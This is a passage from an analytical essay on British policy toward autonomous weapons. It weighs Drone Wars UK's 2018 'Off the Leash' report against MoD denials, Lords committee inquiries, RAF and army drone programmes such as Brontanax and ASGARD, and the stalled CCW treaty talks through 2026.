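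A House of Lords committee that took evidence on autonomous weapons in 2023 was not persuaded by claims of their greater speed and accuracy. It concluded that their net effect was difficult to determine, and the MoD acknowledged this, according to Drone Wars UK's *Lucky Dip* (2025).

### The 2030 forecast, seen from 2026

In 2011 the MoD forecast that drones would attack moving targets independently "with appropriate proportionality and discrimination", but probably not much before 2030. Brimstone can already find and hit a vehicle without further help, but no British programme has publicly demonstrated a machine that can make the legal judgements this condition requires. With just over three years left, this part of the forecast looks no nearer than the MoD expected.

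The aircraft are roughly on schedule. The RAF's new drones, which it calls autonomous collaborative platforms, fly missions alongside crewed jets. The first, StormShroud, entered service in May 2025. According to the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight*, it blinds enemy radars to help Typhoon and F-35B jets. It is a jammer, so the crews of the aircraft it protects still decide whether to fire.

BAE Systems unveiled a closer successor to Taranis, Brontanax ("Thunder King"), at the Farnborough air show in July 2026. It built the aircraft at Warton in Lancashire, where it had also ground-tested Taranis. More than 500 BAE employees have worked on Brontanax, according to UK Defence Journal's *BAE unveils Brontanax first sovereign UK fighter drone*. Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, reported that the RAF will fly it in 2027 to prepare for Storm Fighter, a programme to put such a drone into operation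 around the end of the decade. No flights have yet tested at what point a human would decide on an attack, so that is still a matter of policy. At the same show ten years earlier, BAE had displayed a scenario in which a combat drone found missile sites by itself and then asked a commander on the ground for permission to strike. AIN guessed then that this was 15 years away, which would be 2031.

The army's programmes have moved faster, and they automate the process around the weapon. The MoD's £1 billion "digital targeting web" will connect what it calls sensors, deciders and effectors. These are the systems that find a target, the commanders who decide what to do, with support from AI, and the weapons that attack.

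In ASGARD, the part of the web that the army tried out in Estonia in May 2025, much of the work happens before that decision. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*, a news round-up that also covers the trial, explains that AI identifies and ranks targets, then suggests weapons for destroying them. A further stage covers legal review and collateral damage estimates. A human remains in the loop, but General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that a process that once took hours or days now takes "seconds or minutes". The Patriot shootdowns raise the question of how often anyone will reject a recommendation at that pace.

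The i Paper reported that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out running it that way if legal and ethical considerations changed. Marrison had made almost the same remark about rules of engagement nine years earlier. The i Paper's report is stronger evidence because it describes what an existing system can do, although it relies on unnamed sources.

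In Estonia the army also used two models of one-way attack drone, which destroy themselves when they hit the target. The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, has a range of up to 100 kilometres and on-board AI that helps it resist jamming. The British-made DART 250 flies up to 250 kilometres at more than 400 kilometres an hour. In ASGARD's chain a person approves the target before the drone attacks it, but the drone may carry out the last stage of the attack on its own. The DART 250's manufacturer says that it can fly accurately while an enemy jams satellite navigation, and that its seeker can home in on the jammer. An operator who sends it after a jammer decides to attack before launch, and need not see what the seeker has found.

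## The official denial, the replies to the report and later policy

The MoD's 2017 promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons did not rule out weapons like the DART 250, because the MoD's definition covered only machines that could understand their commander's intent. The MoD itself wrote that no such machine existed or was likely in the near future. Burt's first argument against the denial is that the promise therefore placed no limit on anything Britain was actually developing. This is hard to answer because it relies only on what the MoD had published. Burt also quotes Hayley Evans, who had written on the legal website Lawfare that the definition was too "futuristic" to reveal Britain's position on simpler weapons "actually on the cusp of development".

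### The Lords committee and the refusal to change

A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence had reached much the same conclusion seven months earlier. Its report of April 2018 called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in international debates and its claim to moral leadership. It also warned of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry" in Britain, according to *Lords AI committee*, a summary by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The committee wanted military and AI experts to agree within eight months on a new definition that was the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world.

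The MoD refused within about two weeks. In a written answer of 1 May 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), it said it had "no plans to change the definition". It pointed to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss limits on autonomous weapons, where a group of government experts had not yet agreed on a definition. The government repeated the refusal in its formal response to the committee that June.

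The reason has some force, since other countries had no single definition for Britain to copy. But the committee had also said that Britain's definition "hamstrings" attempts to reach an agreed one, which would mean the government was helping to delay the agreement it was waiting for.

The government also saw no need for a new treaty banning autonomous weapons. In 2015 the Foreign Office told the Guardian that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how wars may be fought, "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". Those rules apply to every weapon, so on this view an autonomous weapon that could not comply with them would already be illegal to use, and there would be no need to ban the others.

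### Treaties, officers and "current" policy

Burt reports that since 2015 Britain had declined to support moves towards a ban at the CCW. It had rejected negotiations on new law for fully autonomous weapons, as had France, Israel, Russia and the United States. He thinks this conflicts with the MoD's claim that Britain "opposes the development of armed autonomous systems".

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A government can decide not to build a weapon and still reject a treaty against it, for example because it expects rivals to cheat. The Foreign Office's reason, that existing law is enough, is harder to reconcile with the MoD's claim. It implies that an autonomous weapon that obeys the law is acceptable, which would leave Britain no general reason to oppose developing one.

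Burt's evidence from senior officers is weaker. He quotes Rear Admiral Paul Bennett, who said at an arms fair in 2017 that the Royal Navy would "embrace autonomy as the future". The quotation does not mention weapons, and a navy can use autonomy to hunt for mines or carry supplies. General Sir Richard Barrons did talk about autonomous weapons, saying that the temptation to have them would be "terrific" because they would be cheaper and more effective and would keep people out of danger. But Barrons had already left his command, and he was predicting pressure on governments, not describing a British plan.

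Burt's last argument responds to the MoD's 2017 statement that its "current" policy was to keep weapons under human control. He writes that policies change, and that planners at first rejected aerial bombing, submarine attacks and atomic weapons on ethical grounds but later accepted all three. This objection applies to any government promise, so it is little evidence of what the MoD intended in 2018. It better supports Burt's remedy, a binding commitment that a later government would find harder to drop.

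### The MoD's reply

When journalists asked about the report, an MoD spokesperson said there was "no intent" to develop weapons "that operate entirely without human input". The spokesperson also promised that British weapons would always be under human control as "an absolute guarantee" of accountability. The promise closely follows the wording of the 2017 publication but leaves out "current", the word Burt had objected to.

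The MoD's reply did not address Burt's evidence, which was about research. The reply was about the weapons the MoD ultimately intended to have, so Burt's findings and the MoD's statement can both be true. Burt blurs this distinction when he writes that "far from having 'no intention'" to develop autonomous weapons, the MoD was doing research that would contribute to them.

The MoD's wording also excluded very little. Telling a drone where to search is human input, even if nobody sees the target before the drone attacks it. The government has since explained that "human control", which sounds stricter, is broader than approval of each attack and includes decisions made during design, testing and training as well as in battle. Britain had already described this approach in a paper for the CCW experts in 2018, the year of the reply to Burt.

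On 12 November, two days after Drone Wars UK published the report, the army began an exercise called Autonomous Warrior on Salisbury Plain. According to the Ministry of Defence's press round-up for that day, more than 200 people were to test over 70 technologies, including surveillance drones and unmanned vehicles. Gavin Williamson, the defence secretary, said the equipment "could revolutionise our Armed Forces". The ministry was openly pursuing autonomy in general. But as the round-up describes the exercise, nothing in it chose and attacked its own targets, so the exercise does not contradict the denial.

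### The press and Parliament

Some of the press coverage claimed more than Burt had. The Independent's headline, *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals*, presented research as if a weapon were already being built. The article said that DASA, the MoD's scheme for outside innovators, was funding research for weapons "able to kill without direct human input". The DASA competitions Burt described were for handling military data and for small power sources, and the one he described from DASA's forerunner was for drone swarms. In the same article, Burt spoke only of "underpinning technology".

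The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* opened by saying that the MoD was "actively" trying to create fully autonomous killer drones. In his launch post, Burt had made the narrower claim that the MoD was "actively funding research into technology supporting the development" of such drones. Further down, the article accurately described the swarm project, including the human who would supervise four missions at once. Drone Wars UK was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had subtitled the post "How the UK is developing the technology to build armed autonomous drones", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that the UK was developing the drones themselves.

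Both outlets printed the MoD's reply, but neither quoted BAE Systems, a university or an MP in response to the report. The Independent also quoted Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, but he had made his remarks in support of a ban the year before.

On 19 November, the Lords debated their committee's report on AI. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, devoted his whole speech to autonomous weapons. He did not mention *Off the Leash*, but he attacked the MoD's definition and the government's decision to wait for the experts at the CCW. The experts had met year after year, he said, and had recommended meeting again each time. "I suggest to the Government that this expert discussion will never end," he told the House, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). He wanted states to begin proper negotiations and the Lords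 to hold a full inquiry.

The government did not change its position. When later asked what representations it had received about the definition, it mentioned only "some" from parliamentarians, according to Parallel Parliament, and repeated that states had reached no consensus.

### A new phrase for human control

The MoD set out a fuller policy in June 2022, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy and a statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which included ethical principles for military AI. The policy called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A witness to a later Lords inquiry welcomed the phrase as something to work with, and said the government was "visibly uncomfortable" with the term "autonomous weapons systems".

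The phrase brought British policy closer to addressing the weapons that Burt was worried about. The MoD's 2017 promises were about a machine that nobody could build, but the new policy covered weapons that select and attack targets, some of which already existed. The policy did not settle how much human involvement would be enough. A member of the inquiry later complained that the MoD had acknowledged a line that machines should not cross but "lacked detail on where this line is drawn", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

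The MoD continued to give its older assurance alongside the new phrase. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, the scholar Enemark quoted the ministry as saying that it did not operate or plan to develop any lethal autonomous weapons. He presumed that it meant only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. Burt had made the same argument in 2018. Enemark reached it by comparing the definitions, without relying on the funding records.

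### Burt's later position

Burt also gave evidence to the inquiry, and his position had changed. In 2018 he had asked for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which he said did not yet exist. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, from April 2023, he adopted a broader definition from Article 36. It covers any technology that applies force based on a computer's processing of sensor data, including many weapons already in service.

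He no longer wanted to ban everything the definition covered. He argued that a treaty should prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot effectively control. The second group would include systems whose workings nobody can explain, that set their own goals, or that are too fast or complex for a person to follow. It would also include any weapon that forms its description of targets through machine learning, or that can change this description without human approval. Other systems, such as automated air defences, would remain legal, but states, manufacturers and commanders would have a duty to keep them under meaningful control.

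This removed a difficulty in the 2018 report, where Burt needed the idea of "truly autonomous" weapons but never defined it. Under the 2023 scheme, a ship's gun like Phalanx would fall under the rules for air defences whether or not it was truly autonomous, and the debate could turn to what those rules should require. The scheme is also stricter than it looks, because many modern systems recognise targets through machine learning. A drone that attacked only tanks could still fall under the ban if it had learned to recognise them from examples.

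Burt also disagreed with the government about existing law. He expected armed forces to use autonomous weapons in situations the law's drafters had never imagined, and states to stretch the law to permit what they were already doing. He argued that a treaty would settle the doubtful cases in advance. He also rejected the strategy's argument that Britain must not give its adversaries an advantage in military AI. He wrote that this reasoning could justify any new weapon, and that little information was available about Russian and Chinese doctrine on military AI.

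### The inquiry and the government's answer

The Lords had set up the inquiry in January 2023, and its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared that December. This time the committee found that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, and it proposed one. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be a system that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in its critical functions.

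The committee's first definition is close to the one Burt took from the ICRC. It would probably cover the Brimstone missile too, so adopting it could have forced the MoD to admit it already owned a fully autonomous weapon.

The government declined to adopt any definition. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) explains the refusal at more length than the MoD did in 2018. The government argued that campaigners and other states tended to treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban, and that a ban would threaten British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also argued that adversaries had made no similar commitments and would use international law to restrain others while they carried on. It repeated that existing law prohibited the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

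Its most interesting objection was that such definitions describe what a weapon could do and ignore the controls on it. A ban based on them might therefore cover a weapon even if its owners had prevented it from acting autonomously. Taranis, for example, searched for targets by itself but waited for a commander's approval. The approval is what matters to the government. Burt told the inquiry that a technical upgrade could remove the need for approval in some of the newest weapons. Burt and the government can both be right about the engineering and still disagree about whether the law should judge a weapon by its current settings or by what it could become.

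In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), Drone Wars UK dismissed the response as "a public relations document" and mocked the idea that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russia. The mockery is slightly unfair, because the government feared the ban that might follow a definition. But that fear does not explain why Parliament should have to do without a working definition for its own use. According to Parallel Parliament, Browne said in a Lords debate in April 2024 that members had to make "a series of inferential leaps" to guess the government's approach. Members understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which he thought left several important terms unclear.

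The government was more open about human control than the MoD had been in 2018. It said that the right amount of control depends on the circumstances, so a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a city would. It also agreed that personnel need proper training before they "operate or are given operational command of" autonomous weapons. Five years earlier, the MoD had said that Britain had no intention of developing such weapons. Because there is no official definition of them, nobody outside government can tell whether its plans have changed or only its use of the term.

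The 2025 Strategic Defence Review continued in this direction. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, told the Commons on 30 June that the review planned for networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems". According to Westminster Brief, he said complying with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as Britain looked to use more weapons with AI. The Foreign Office had taken the same position in 2015, but the government now openly expected to buy such weapons.

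### Britain and the talks in Geneva

Britain became more active at the CCW after 2018, though it did not support a ban of the kind Burt wanted. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons, including measures against any that by their nature could not be used lawfully. In May it joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility. Both texts mostly restate what existing law forbids, which fits the government's view that existing law is sufficient. Later that year Britain joined a consensus that the experts should draw up "elements of an instrument", which left open whether the result would be binding.

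By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft rules were ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reported that France joined their statement but Britain did not. France had opposed negotiations alongside Britain when Burt wrote his report. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee in New York voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

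The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one state can block the rest. At its review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled. Browne had complained that the discussion would never end, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks among the treaty's 128 members will continue until 2028.

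The outcome partly supports the British government's 2024 argument, since Russia has been unwilling to accept limits. But the government had warned that adversaries would use legal instruments to restrain British research, whereas in Geneva Russia was blocking one. The government had also called the CCW's expert group the "most appropriate" forum for negotiations, though Russia in practice has a veto there.

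### What became of the recommendations

The government rejected Burt's request for a new definition and has not published the annual research list he wanted. His other main recommendations had varied results.

| What Burt asked for in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A CCW mandate by the end of 2019 to negotiate a ban, with British proposals for the text | States had still not agreed to negotiate in November 2026 |
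| A binding promise never to use fully autonomous weapons | In 2024 the government said it opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but made no binding promise |
| Human control over every attack, by commanders who understand the weapon and the situation | The government promised involvement suited to the context, spread over the weapon's whole life |
| An investigation by the Commons Defence Committee and the Joint Human Rights Committee | A special Lords committee investigated in 2023 |
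| An ethical framework for research | The MoD published its own principles in 2022 |
| A study of AI for spotting early signs of conflict, perhaps at the Alan Turing Institute | In 2025 the technology secretary pressed the institute to do more military research |
| A broad public debate | In 2024 the government said that defence does not usually consult the public at large |

The government has publicly committed to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control "at all times", regardless of how it uses AI in the systems around them. It has not made a similar promise that a person will approve each conventional attack.

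The Lords inquiry came closest to what Burt had asked for, but he can take little credit for it. The Lords committee on AI had already said in April 2018, seven months before *Off the Leash* appeared, that military AI deserved a full inquiry of its own.
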